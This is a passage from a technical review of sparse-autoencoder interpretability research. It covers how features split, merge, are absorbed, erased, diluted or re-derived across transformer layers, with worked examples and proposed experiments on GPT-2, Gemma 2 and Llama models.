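Balcells and colleagues also looked for downstream features with exactly two very similar upstream features. If both upstream features have a necessity of at least 0.999, the downstream feature resembles a logical AND, because both are active on at least 99.8% of the tokens where it is active. If both have a sufficiency of at least 0.999, it resembles an OR, because it is almost always active when either one is.

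| Type | Upstream features | Downstream feature |
|---|---|---|
| AND-like | Places in the Baltic region; place names, especially Estonia, and people in legal matters | Estonia |
| AND-like | Animals, specifically sheep; the word "Lamb" next to a certain suffix | Lamb |
| OR-like | Organisations with "Life" in their name; MetLife Stadium and Half-Life | "Life" |
| OR-like | Current status or ongoing actions; current states or occurrences | "currently" |

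The 0.999 cut-off is strict. With fewer than 1,000 tokens in the denominator, it allows no exceptions. But it tests only half of each logical relation. A true AND also requires the downstream feature to be active whenever both upstream features are. If the two upstream features are active together on 8,000 tokens and the downstream feature is active only on 1,000 of those, both necessities are 1, but the downstream feature is much narrower than the AND. A true OR also requires at least one upstream feature to be active whenever the downstream feature is. An OR-like combination that meets this condition and whose upstream features rarely overlap is a merge as defined above.

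In the Estonia case, both upstream features already respond to Estonia, and the word itself identifies the country, so the model probably did not combine two variables. Instead, the layer 1 dictionary may represent Estonia with two overlapping features, while the layer 2 dictionary has a dedicated one.

"Lamb" is a better candidate for computation, because the word can also be a surname. If the downstream feature is active on the animal but not on people called Lamb, the model must have combined the word with its context. The automatic descriptions are too vague to show whether this happens, but checking the feature on texts about people called Lamb would be a simple test.

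The two "Life" features are in layer 0, whose dictionary takes only the embeddings as input, so they cannot depend on the surrounding text. They probably respond to different tokens for the same word, such as "Life" with and without a space before it. If the two embeddings already point in similar directions, the layer 1 dictionary could merge the features with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. Otherwise, the first attention block or MLP probably added a shared direction to both.

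The two upstream features for "currently" have almost synonymous descriptions, which suggests that two redundant features became one. The published measures compare features only between adjacent layers, so they do not show how often these two are active together. If they are usually active together, the layer 1 dictionary spread one variable over two entries. If they are active on different tokens, the case is more like "Life".

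Removing features could provide causal evidence. If a downstream feature is a real AND of two upstream features, removing either one should switch it off. Confirming an OR would require removing both upstream features at once on tokens where both are active, which Balcells and colleagues did not do.

### Splitting with dictionary width

Features also split when the activations stay the same and only the dictionary gets wider. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues cite an early example. A small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while a larger SAE had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

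Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features each. They moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured the effect on reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smallest. Adding features without a close counterpart to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed. Adding features with a closer counterpart tended to make reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice.

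One of the 657 features is active on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this feature was active than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher. A wider dictionary can therefore make features appear for the first time as well as split existing ones, again without any change in the model.

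Some features in the larger SAEs were each similar to several features in a smaller one, which does not fit a simple picture of one feature splitting into several. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary could have three features for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one could have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape. *Tree SAE* (2026) calls this composition and distinguishes it from splitting, where the dictionary has specialised features but no general one.

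Combining features that are active together lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular unit vectors, each with an activation of 1. Two separate features give an L0 of 2 and an L1 penalty of 2. A single "blue square" feature along the diagonal reconstructs the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces L0 to 1 and the L1 penalty to about 1.41.

To test whether real features are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them per direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared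 with 20% for guessing. The parts explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions, which leaves much of the difference between features unexplained.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features. This weakens the case for treating AND-like patterns as evidence of computation. A "blue square" feature in one dictionary has a necessity of 1 with respect to both "blue" and "square" in another, even though both dictionaries describe the same vectors. The Estonia pattern could arise in the same way if the layer 2 dictionary happened to have a separate entry for Estonia and the layer 1 dictionary did not.

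Dictionaries of equal width can also differ in how finely they divide a given variable. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of allocating entries. If variable $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of inputs and receives $n_i$ entries, training minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

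where $N$ is the dictionary width and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that variable. If the next layer strengthens one variable, errors on it cost more, and the optimal dictionary may give it more entries. The variable would then seem to split between layers although the model had only made it stronger.

The features for some variables could go on splitting almost indefinitely. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points on a circle and found that the loss could keep falling as dozens of features covered the circle, each active on a smaller arc. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra features stopped helping early on. In a simulation with one variable whose features could keep splitting and many simple variables, a dictionary with 100 million entries represented only 3 million variables, because most of the entries went to that one variable. They leave open whether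 SAEs for language models behave this way. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that splitting is unavoidable when the reconstruction has to be accurate and a variable has more dimensions than the number of features that may be active for it.

### Feature absorption

Sometimes a general feature survives but is inactive on some of the tokens it should cover, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption. In a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 detects tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It is inactive on the token "short", and feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, is active instead.

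Feature 1085 also represents the initial S on this token, as the general feature does on others. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe uses to recognise an initial S. That is about a fifth of the general feature's similarity, but feature 1085's activation is about five times as large, so it contributes about as much along the probe direction. Removing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After Chanin and colleagues took the probe direction out of feature 1085, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

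As with "blue square", the cause is that the SAE can use fewer active features. Every "short" token starts with S, so one feature can represent both facts, and the general feature can stay inactive. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial variables in 50 dimensions. When the variables were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the general feature became inactive wherever the specific one was active, and the specific feature's direction became the sum of the two variables' directions. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. The rate showed no obvious trend with depth, though their test works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because after that attention has already moved the spelling information to another token.

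Absorption can make an unchanged variable seem to split or vanish between layers. Suppose that 1,000 tokens start with S. In one layer the general feature is active on all of them, and in the next it is inactive on 150 because more specific features have absorbed them. The correlation between the two general features is $\sqrt{0.85} \approx 0.92$, below the threshold of 0.95. If the general feature is instead inactive on a different 150 tokens in each layer, the two features overlap on 700 of their 850 tokens each, and the correlation is about 0.82. This would be counted as one disappearance and one first appearance, although the model's information about the first letter did not change.

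Decoder cosine similarity is less sensitive to these gaps because the general feature can keep its direction, but the absorbing features do change direction. If a specific feature has its own direction in one layer and an equal mixture of that direction and the general one in the next, the cosine similarity between its decoder vectors in the two layers is only 0.71.

Layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B may be particularly prone to this. The dictionary with the "short" example has less than half the L0 of the dictionaries that SAE Match used for layers 2 and 4. Sparser dictionaries absorb more, so a feature followed through these layers could seem to split at layer 3 and merge again at layer 4 without any change in the model.

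A dictionary that is too narrow can also make features appear to merge. *Feature Hedging* (2025) tested two artificial variables, the second of which was present 20% of the time when the first was present and 10% of the time otherwise. An SAE with too few features mixed the two when the sparsity penalty was weak, while one with enough features separated them.

Overlap between variables does not always lead to merging, though. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on data with 256 known variables, many of them nested. None of the runs produced a merge, and 5 of the 20 runs at a width of 512 produced a split. However, the SAEs recovered only 0.42% of the variables, so the absence of merges is weak evidence about dictionaries that work well.

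### Separating computation from dictionary effects

When a feature splits as the dictionary gets wider, both dictionaries describe the same activations, so the split cannot be something the model computed. A split between layers is harder to interpret because both the activations and the dictionary have changed. To separate the two causes, one can repeat the match at several widths. If a parent in layer $l$ matches two children in layer $l+1$, all from dictionaries of the same width, one can look for the children in a wider dictionary of layer $l$ and for the parent in a narrower dictionary of layer $l+1$.

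| Wider dictionary, layer $l$ | Narrower dictionary, layer $l+1$ | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contains both children | Contains the parent | The split depends on dictionary width |
| Contains only the parent | Contains both children | The model separated the two cases between the layers |
| Contains both children | Contains both children | Layer $l$ already had the distinction, and layer $l+1$ may have strengthened it |
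| Contains only the parent | Contains the parent | Unclear; the distinction may be weak or new |

If one parent in layer $l$ splits into two children in layer $l+1$ at every dictionary width tested, that is the best evidence that the split reflects computation. It is not conclusive, because an even wider dictionary of layer $l$ might contain the children. The dictionaries should have similar L0 values, since sparsity affects both splitting and absorption.

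Two further checks do not require dictionaries of several widths. The first holds the dictionary fixed and changes the activations, much as Droste and colleagues did to measure the MLP's contribution. It would run the layer $l+1$ encoder on the residual stream from before the layer, rescaled to the usual length. If the two children were already active on their own 600 and 400 tokens, the layer would not have been needed to separate them. The second check trains a linear probe on the layer $l$ stream to tell the two sets of tokens apart. A successful probe shows that the information was available at layer $l$, but not that the model used it.

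Gemma Scope and Llama Scope come in two widths, so researchers could use them to run the width test without training new dictionaries. Testing "special", "Estonia" or "Life" in GPT-2 small would require new dictionaries for the layers involved, because Bloom's dictionaries have one width and those of Leask and colleagues cover only layer 8.

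## Disappearance and erasure

Splitting and merging can make a feature seem to vanish while its information is still in the residual stream. In other cases the transformer may really have removed something. Suppose that a layer 7 feature with direction $d$ is active on the word "evidence" and that no feature in layer 8 resembles it. There are four possible reasons:

- *Erasure.* An attention block or MLP between the two dictionaries has written the opposite of $d$, so the stream no longer holds the information there.
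- *Dilution.* The stream holds as much of $d$ as before, but the rest of the vector has grown, so $d$ makes up a smaller share of it.
- *Transformation.* The information now belongs to other features, because the feature has split or merged or because the layer has moved the information to another direction.
- *A dictionary gap.* The information is still there along $d$, but the layer 8 dictionary has no feature for it.

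To help tell disappearance from erasure, one can measure the amount stored along the old direction, $d \cdot x$, without rescaling. One can also test whether a linear probe can still find the information anywhere in the vector.

| Reason | Amount along $d$ | Can a probe still find the information? |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Falls to near zero | Not unless the stream holds another copy |
| Dilution | Unchanged | Yes |
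| Transformation | Unchanged or lower | Usually |
| Dictionary gap | Unchanged | Yes |

The disappearance rates for GPT-2 small combine all four cases, which can overlap. For example, a block that moves information to another direction has to erase it along $d$ and write it elsewhere.

### Dilution by growing vectors

Suppose a feature contributes 10 along its direction $d$ to a vector of length 100. Later blocks add other information until the vector has length 200, but none of them writes along $d$. The contribution is still 10, but its share of the length has fallen from 10% to 5%. If the next dictionary's feature activates only at a share of 7% or more, it stays inactive even though nothing has removed the information.

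Because of layer normalisation, the input that later blocks receive along $d$ also halves. *SiameseNorm* (2026), which proposes a different normalisation scheme, notes that new information faces the same problem, because later layers have to write larger and larger outputs to have much effect on a growing stream.

*Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) measured how the length of residual stream vectors changes across layers in several models. In GPT-2 XL, the length increased by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. A contribution that stays constant over these 36 layers loses about four-fifths of its share of the length. Between two adjacent layers, a share of 10% falls only to about 9.6%. Dilution can therefore explain why a feature fades over many layers, but a single step should make a feature vanish only if it was already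 close to its threshold. The effect may be larger in GPT-2 small, where growth speeds up with depth. In some other models, the vectors become shorter over part of the network.

Whether a diluted feature drops out also depends on how the SAE was trained. Gemma Scope rescales each layer's activations to a common size. In the example, reconstructing the feature's contribution would reduce the squared error by only a quarter as much at the later layer as at the earlier one. The sparsity penalty for an active feature would be the same if the sparsity coefficient had not changed. Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries use vectors at their original length, so reconstructing a contribution of 10 reduces the squared error by 100 at either layer. The feature could still drop out if other variables have grown and account for more of the error.

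### The reconstruction-error test

If a feature has vanished only because the next dictionary lacks an entry for it, its contribution should appear in the next layer's reconstruction error. To test this, Balcells and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small. Whenever a vanished feature was active, they projected the next layer's error vector $\varepsilon'$ onto the feature's old direction $d$, giving $d \cdot \varepsilon'$. If the next dictionary missed the feature completely and $d$ had length one, this projection should rise roughly one for one with the feature's activation. They saw no sign of such a relationship and concluded that the features no longer exist downstream, possibly because they have split or merged.

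The result counts against dictionary gaps as the usual explanation, at least for information that stays along the same direction. It does not show that the information has left the stream, because the test covers only one of two terms. If $\hat{x}'$ is the next layer's reconstruction, then

$$d \cdot x' = d \cdot \hat{x}' + d \cdot \varepsilon'.$$

Suppose the stream still has a component of 10 along $d$, and two other features together reconstruct 9.5 of it. The reconstruction error then has a component of only 0.5 along $d$, although the layer has removed nothing. Projecting the whole vector $x'$ onto $d$ would show the full 10.

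The test also cannot detect information that has moved. If the layer erases a variable along $d$ and writes it along another direction, the projection onto $d$ is near zero whether or not the next dictionary has a feature for the new direction. A variable spread over several new features leaves little error for the same reason as in the example above.

For this test, Balcells and colleagues also changed the criterion for disappearance from a Pearson correlation below 0.95 to a necessity below 0.4 for every feature in the next layer. The children of a split have a necessity close to 1, so the parent does not count as vanished. When three equally common features that never overlap merge into one, each has a necessity of about 0.33, so all three count as vanished. The test therefore probably included merges but few clean splits, and its result may not apply to the many features that fail only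 the Pearson threshold.

The test's sensitivity is also unclear. The published plots include activations as low as 0.1% of a feature's maximum, but the method description gives a cut-off of 10%. With such weak activations included, even a real gap would be hard to see. One could check the sensitivity by deleting a persistent feature from the next dictionary and testing whether the projection recovers it.

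### How a block erases a direction

To erase information, a block must read it and write its negative. An MLP neuron with opposite input and output weights can do this, and so can an attention head that attends to the current token and reverses the sign of whatever it reads along $d$. In both cases, if we simplify layer normalisation to division by the vector's length, the block adds

$$-g\,\frac{d \cdot x}{\|x\|}\,d,$$

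where the gain $g$ depends on the block's weights. The amount left along $d$ is

$$(d \cdot x)\left(1 - \frac{g}{\|x\|}\right).$$

The block erases the feature completely only if its gain $g$ equals the length of the vector. With a gain of 100, it removes all of the feature from a vector of length 100 but only half from one of length 200. If the length is 80, it overshoots and leaves a quarter of the original amount with the opposite sign.

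Layer normalisation hides the residual stream's length from the block that reads it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that two vectors with similar directions but different lengths can therefore produce similar outputs from a block. Heimersheim and Turner's favoured explanation for the growth of the stream, which they describe as a guess, is that cancelling old features exactly is difficult, while writing new ones 4.5% larger makes the old ones matter less. They found that the later MLPs of GPT-2 XL also produce larger outputs when given random inputs of a fixed size, so the growth is at least partly built into the weights.

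Exact cancellation should be easier where the length is predictable. The first token of a text has no earlier context, so its vector is the same in every text that begins with that token.

### Erasure in a four-layer transformer

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some components perform "memory management" by clearing parts of the residual stream that earlier layers had filled. They argued that space in the stream must be in high demand because a typical MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their outputs. As examples of memory management, the researchers pointed to MLP neurons with nearly opposite input and output weights, and to attention heads that mostly attend to the current token and write roughly the negative of what they read.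 They cautioned that such components might delete information only in certain contexts.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, gave a concrete demonstration in GELU-4L, a model with four layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. They measured how much of a component's output $b$ remains in a vector $a$ with the projection ratio

$$\text{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}.$$

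A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. The ratio does not fall just because the stream has grown, as a share of the vector's length would, so dilution cannot be mistaken for erasure.

On 300 samples of the training data, the output of one attention head in layer 0 had a ratio of about 1 until the end of layer 1. After the attention block of layer 2, the median ratio was 0.12. Six of that block's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of the earlier head's output. The middle half of the samples ranged from 70% to 113%, so the heads sometimes removed more than the earlier head had written. This would be expected if the heads have no access to the vector's length, though other causes are possible.

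Janiak and colleagues tested for causation by subtracting the early head's output from the input that determines what the six heads write. The six heads then mostly stopped opposing that output, and the median ratio after the block was 0.91. Their opposition was therefore a response to the early head's output, not a coincidence.

The study also showed how erasure can mislead an analysis. Direct logit attribution estimates a component's effect on the next token by applying the model's output matrix to what the component writes, ignoring any later changes to it. By this measure, the early head pushed the prediction toward "bottom" rather than "top" in a sentence about a cupboard. But replacing the head's input with unrelated text left its apparent contribution unchanged. On average, the later heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent effect on predictions.

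Since that contribution was the same for unrelated text, at least part of what the later heads erase seems to be constant. An SAE would probably represent a constant vector in its decoder bias rather than with a feature. The experiment is good evidence that erasure occurs, but it might not make any dictionary feature disappear. Janiak and colleagues also stress that they studied one head in one small model.

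### Erasure in larger models

The clearest cases of erasure in larger models involve massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream on a few tokens, often the first. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them through seven Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One or two early blocks create these values, which persist through most of the network. Near the end, one or more blocks write values of about the same size with the opposite sign. If we count attention blocks and MLPs separately, this happens at block 62 of 64 in Llama 2 7B, at the last block in Llama 3 8B, and at four of the last seven blocks in Qwen2.5 14B.

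Massive activations are nearly constant and barely depend on the text, so this result fits the idea that predictable vectors are easier to cancel. We can infer little from it about whether late layers also erase specific information such as "evidence". Late cancellation isn't universal, since massive activations keep growing until just before the output in the standard transformer that *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) uses as a baseline.

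Middle layers do not remove massive activations, even though their weights could in principle subtract them. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) attributes this to "read-blindness", meaning that the weights that read from the residual stream are largely insensitive to these directions, although every layer continues to write along them. Information can therefore persist because no later block reads it, whether or not it is still useful.

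Other studies look for erasure across the whole network, and their results seem to conflict. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares the input and output weights of MLP neurons in 12 models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the early and middle layers, many neurons strengthen the direction they detect. In the last few layers, more neurons weaken it. Gerstner and Schütze call these depletion neurons and suggest that they remove attributes the model does not need to predict the next token, but had not yet tested this by disabling the neurons.

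Weights alone can also be misleading. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B appears from its weights to remove the prediction "again", but it slightly strengthens that prediction on words such as "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found nearly the opposite order in Llama 3.1 70B. It measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream it was added to on ten maths problems, where a negative value suggests erasure. The values were briefly positive at the start, then negative for most layers in the first half of the model. They became positive around the middle, where layers also began to change the stream much less, except for the last few. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) found a similar change of sign in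 Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, at 43–75% of the model's depth depending on the model and the task.

The two kinds of measurement can disagree. A neuron's weights do not show how often it is active, and Gerstner and Schütze did not include attention. The cosine similarity covers a layer's entire output, but the strongest parts of the stream dominate its value. Suppose the stream holds 10 along one direction and 1 along another, and a layer subtracts 1 from the strong part and adds 1 to the weak part. The cosine similarity is about −0.63, which looks like erasure, but the layer has removed only a tenth of the strong part and has doubled the weak one. Csordás and colleagues warn that superposition complicates their interpretation and that the measure misses new features that a layer writes while it erases old ones.

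### Do later layers delete information to make room?

The disappearances in GPT-2 small could be due to later layers deleting old information to make room. That explanation requires three things to be true: the information is gone, a component removed it, and removing it benefited other information.

Room in the stream is limited mainly by interference. When more directions are in use than there are dimensions, a block that reads along one direction also picks up a little of the others. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$, so an unneeded contribution of size 10 adds noise of about 0.36 to an unrelated reading. Fifty such contributions add about 2.5 if their effects are independent. Erasing them would make room, but writing new information with greater strength can also do so, by diluting the old contributions without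 deleting them.

The timing of erasure only partly supports the claim. Depletion neurons in the last few layers of recent models fit it, but the results of Csordás and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues point to the first half of the network. The fit is worst for GPT-2, because its depletion neurons are mostly in the earlier layers, according to earlier work described by Gerstner and Schütze, while Balcells and colleagues found that features disappear most often in the later ones. Attention heads could still erase features in those later layers, but depletion neurons are unlikely to explain why more features disappear there.

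If lack of room were a serious constraint, models might also benefit from an easier way to erase information. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, trained transformers in which every attention block and MLP could remove the residual stream's content along a learned direction. The operation uses the unnormalised vector, so its length is known. At 160 million and 290 million parameters, these models predicted text about as well as standard ones. This suggests that lack of room is not a serious constraint, but the evidence is weak because each block could erase along only one direction and the design also restricted which part of the stream produced the output. *Toy transformers may represent belief state geometry* reports a toy experiment in which narrowing the residual stream was not enough by itself to make a small transformer drop information no longer useful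 for prediction.

Erasure could also serve a different purpose. A late layer might remove a direction because it would otherwise favor the wrong next token, even if there were plenty of room. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would have to follow one variable through several steps:

1. Choose a variable whose value is known for every token, and measure $d \cdot x$ after each block until it falls.
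2. Train probes on the whole vector before and after the fall, to check that the variable has not simply moved to another direction.
3. Find the block that writes against $d$ and hide the variable from it, as Janiak and colleagues did. The amount along $d$ should then stay high.
4. With the old information still in place, measure how accurately later blocks read new features, and compare features whose directions overlap with $d$ with features whose directions do not.

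If the block was making room for other features, preventing the erasure should mainly impair the overlapping features. If it was suppressing an unwanted prediction, preventing the erasure should mainly affect the tokens that $d$ favors. Gemma 2 2B would suit this experiment because it has depletion neurons in its last layers and a public dictionary at every layer. With those dictionaries, researchers could also check whether the matching SAE feature still disappears when they prevent the erasure.

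## Features computed again at a later layer

A variable that one layer erases from the residual stream may return at a later layer. This is re-derivation if the later layer computes the variable again from other information. For example, the residual stream at the token "evidence" might lose the information that the passage describes a trial, and a later layer might compute it again from the earlier words "judge" and "verdict".

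Three other events can look the same when we compare dictionaries:

- *Reappearance in the dictionaries.* The stream holds the variable throughout, but the dictionaries of some middle layers have no feature for it.
- *Refreshing.* Layers keep writing along the variable's direction while it is still there, so new contributions gradually replace old ones.
- *Retrieval.* The variable disappears from this position but survives at another one, and attention copies it back.

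A later layer retrieves a variable if another position holds the variable itself, and re-derives it if that position holds only clues to it. If a vector holds no information about a variable, a later layer can recover it only by attending to other positions. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, used this reasoning to explain why information about a token can increase again at its own position. In practice, however, researchers usually call a variable "lost" when a linear probe cannot find it. The vector may still hold the variable in a more complicated form, and a later MLP could make it linearly readable again without attention.

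Some layers seem to add more of what is already in the residual stream. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) calculated how a layer of Llama 3.1 8B responds to small changes in its input along the directions that made up the largest share of the preceding layer's output, in cases where the layer partly reversed that output. The responses clustered around −1, where the layer cancelled the change completely, and 0.5, where it added half as much again.

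Refreshing can make a variable look re-derived after an experiment deletes it, even though it would have stayed in the stream without the deletion. Suppose the stream holds 10 along a direction, and each layer removes 30% of the current amount and writes 3 more. The amount stays at 10, although only 2.4 of the original contribution is left after four layers. If a researcher deletes the whole amount, the next three layers raise it to 3, 5.1 and then 6.6.

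### A feature with a three-layer gap

Suppose a Gemma 2 2B feature for evidence in court has close matches in the dictionaries for layers 8 and 12 but not in those for layers 9 to 11. Three tests can help explain the gap.

1. Train a linear probe for the variable on the stream after each of layers 9, 10 and 11. If it succeeds, the variable never left, which rules out both retrieval and re-derivation. Failure is weaker evidence, because the variable may have taken a form that only a nonlinear probe can read.
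2. Remove the variable's direction from the stream after layers 9 to 11, and measure the layer 12 feature. If the feature weakens, it depended on information carried through the gap. Where a probe has found the variable along a new direction, that direction has to be removed too.
3. Stop this position from attending to other positions in layer 12, the last layer before the feature returns. If the feature then stays inactive, layer 12 needed information from elsewhere in the text.

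| Explanation | Probe in layers 9–11 | Removing the direction there | Blocking attention in layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary gap | Succeeds | Large effect | Little effect |
| Refreshing | Succeeds | Partial effect | Partial effect if attention does the refreshing |
| Retrieval | Fails | Little effect | Large effect from the position that stores the variable |
| Re-derivation from other tokens | Fails | Little effect | Large effect from the positions that hold clues |
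| Nonlinear form at the same position | Linear probe fails | Little effect | Little effect |

Distinguishing retrieval from re-derivation also requires probing the other positions and blocking attention to each one in turn. Blocking attention can disrupt much else in the layer, so the results need to be compared with those from blocking positions that should not matter.

In the removal test, editing the stream after layer 9 changes the vectors after layers 10 and 11, so directions found in the undisturbed model may no longer capture the whole variable. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for removing all linearly readable information about a concept, handles this by fitting an eraser at one layer, applying it, and using the edited vectors to fit the next one. In our example, this would mean fitting erasers after layers 9, 10 and 11 in turn.

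### Activation Transport Operators

Szablewski and Masiak use a single linear map between two layers to test many features at once. They call such a map an Activation Transport Operator. If $v_l$ is a token's residual stream vector after layer $l$, the map predicts the vector at the same position $k$ layers later:

$$\hat v_{l+k} = T_r\,v_l + b.$$

The matrix $T_r$ has rank $r$, so it passes on only $r$ dimensions of its input. It comes from fitting a full matrix with ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) and keeping the $r$ strongest components.

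They score the prediction separately for each feature $f$ of the later layer's dictionary, along its decoder direction $d_f$:

$$a_{\text{true}} = d_f \cdot v_{l+k}, \qquad a_{\text{pred}} = d_f \cdot \hat v_{l+k}.$$

The score is R², the share of the variance in $a_{\text{true}}$ that $a_{\text{pred}}$ explains. Szablewski and Masiak interpret a high R² as a sign that the activation was transported linearly, and a low R² as a sign that later layers synthesised it.

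The experiment used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 features, and 250,000 tokens of text for fitting and testing. At each target layer, about 5% of the features were selected, with preference given to those with a coherent meaning and a clear effect on the model, and scored only on tokens where they were active. For target layer 10, many features had an R² above 0.95 at distances of one and four layers. R² fell with distance and was generally lower for later target layers.

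Szablewski and Masiak also replaced stream vectors with the predicted ones at five positions in sequences of 256 tokens. This damaged the model's predictions less than 1.2% as much as setting the same vectors to zero for distances under five layers, and 7.1% as much at ten layers.

To find out how well any linear map of rank $r$ could do, they used canonical correlation analysis. This method finds the direction in the earlier vectors and the direction in the later vectors whose values correlate most strongly. It then finds the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on, which gives a series of correlations $\rho_1 \ge \rho_2 \ge \dots$. If we rescale the later vectors so that every direction has the same variance, the best possible map explains

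$$R^2_{\text{ceiling}}(r) = \frac{1}{d_{\text{model}}}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i^2,$$

where $d_{\text{model}}$ is 2,304, the number of dimensions of the stream. Transport efficiency is the fitted map's R² in the rescaled space divided by this ceiling. At a distance of one layer, efficiency rose almost linearly with rank and approached the ceiling near full rank. At seven and ten layers, it levelled off earlier and at lower values.

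The same correlations give an estimate of how many dimensions take part in linear transport:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(\rho_i^2\right)^2}.$$

For target layer 10, the results were:

| Distance | Effective dimensions | Share of the stream's 2,304 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2,198 | 95% |
| 7 layers | 1,453 | 63% |
| 10 layers | 1,291 | 56% |

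If 1,000 correlations equal 1 and the rest equal 0, the formula correctly gives 1,000. But if all 2,304 correlations equal 0.1, it gives 2,304, although a linear map could explain only 1% of the variance. The formula mainly measures how evenly predictability is spread over the dimensions, rather than how strong it is, so the figure of 2,198 does not mean that 95% of the stream's content passes through a layer unchanged.

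### The dip at layer 21

Predictions for layer 21 were worst when made from ten layers earlier and improved again from layers further back. Szablewski and Masiak found this counterintuitive and left it for further work.

Re-derivation would produce such a dip. In the example with the three-layer gap, a map from layer 8 to layer 12 could predict the feature well because the variable is present in both layers, while maps to layer 12 from layers 9, 10 and 11 would fail. So a high R² across several layers does not show that the layers in between carried the feature. Only maps that start inside the gap can test that.

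But the dip has other possible causes. Retrieval would produce the same dip, because the maps use only one token position. The early stream mostly encodes the current token, so a linear map from an early layer may partly act as a lookup table of the average later activation for each common token. Szablewski and Masiak also left out features with an R² of −1 or lower. If they applied this filter separately at each distance, the averages may cover different sets of features, and dropping more of the worst ones at long distances would raise the average there. The dip is in an average over many features, so it does not identify any single feature that the model lost and recovered.

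### Does a failed prediction mean new computation?

A low R² is weak evidence that a layer has computed a feature anew, because attention may have copied the feature from another token, where it had existed for many layers. Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge that they may miss such copying and suggest fitting maps between different positions.

R² can also be low for a feature that the stream carries in full. Suppose a feature's contribution averages 10 on the tokens where it is active, with a variance of 1, and passes through several layers unchanged. Those layers also add unrelated information that overlaps with the feature's direction and has a variance of 1. A map that predicts the carried part perfectly, but none of the added information, has an R² of only 0.5. R² measures how well the map predicts differences between active tokens, and these can be small compared with the contribution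 itself.

An MLP could also change an activation nonlinearly, for instance by capping it at some value. The later activation would then depend entirely on the earlier one, but a linear map could not reproduce it exactly.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Szablewski and Masiak note that they underestimate how many features later layers synthesise, because the map can combine several earlier features. They tested only one model, so the balance between these errors could differ in other models.

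A feature that is really new to the residual stream has not necessarily been computed again, since it may never have existed before. Using shared dictionaries, Lawson and colleagues found that a feature is often active at only one layer on a given token, but this does not show that the variable it represents was absent at the other layers.

### Variables that return after removal

More direct experiments remove a variable and check whether later layers restore it. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) did this in a transformer that processes images and brightness measurements of galaxies. A linear probe on the average token vector after the first block predicted a galaxy's spatial extent with an R² of 0.903. Erasing one direction with the LEACE method reduced the R² to 0. Just after the attention step of the second block,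 the R² was back at 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model.

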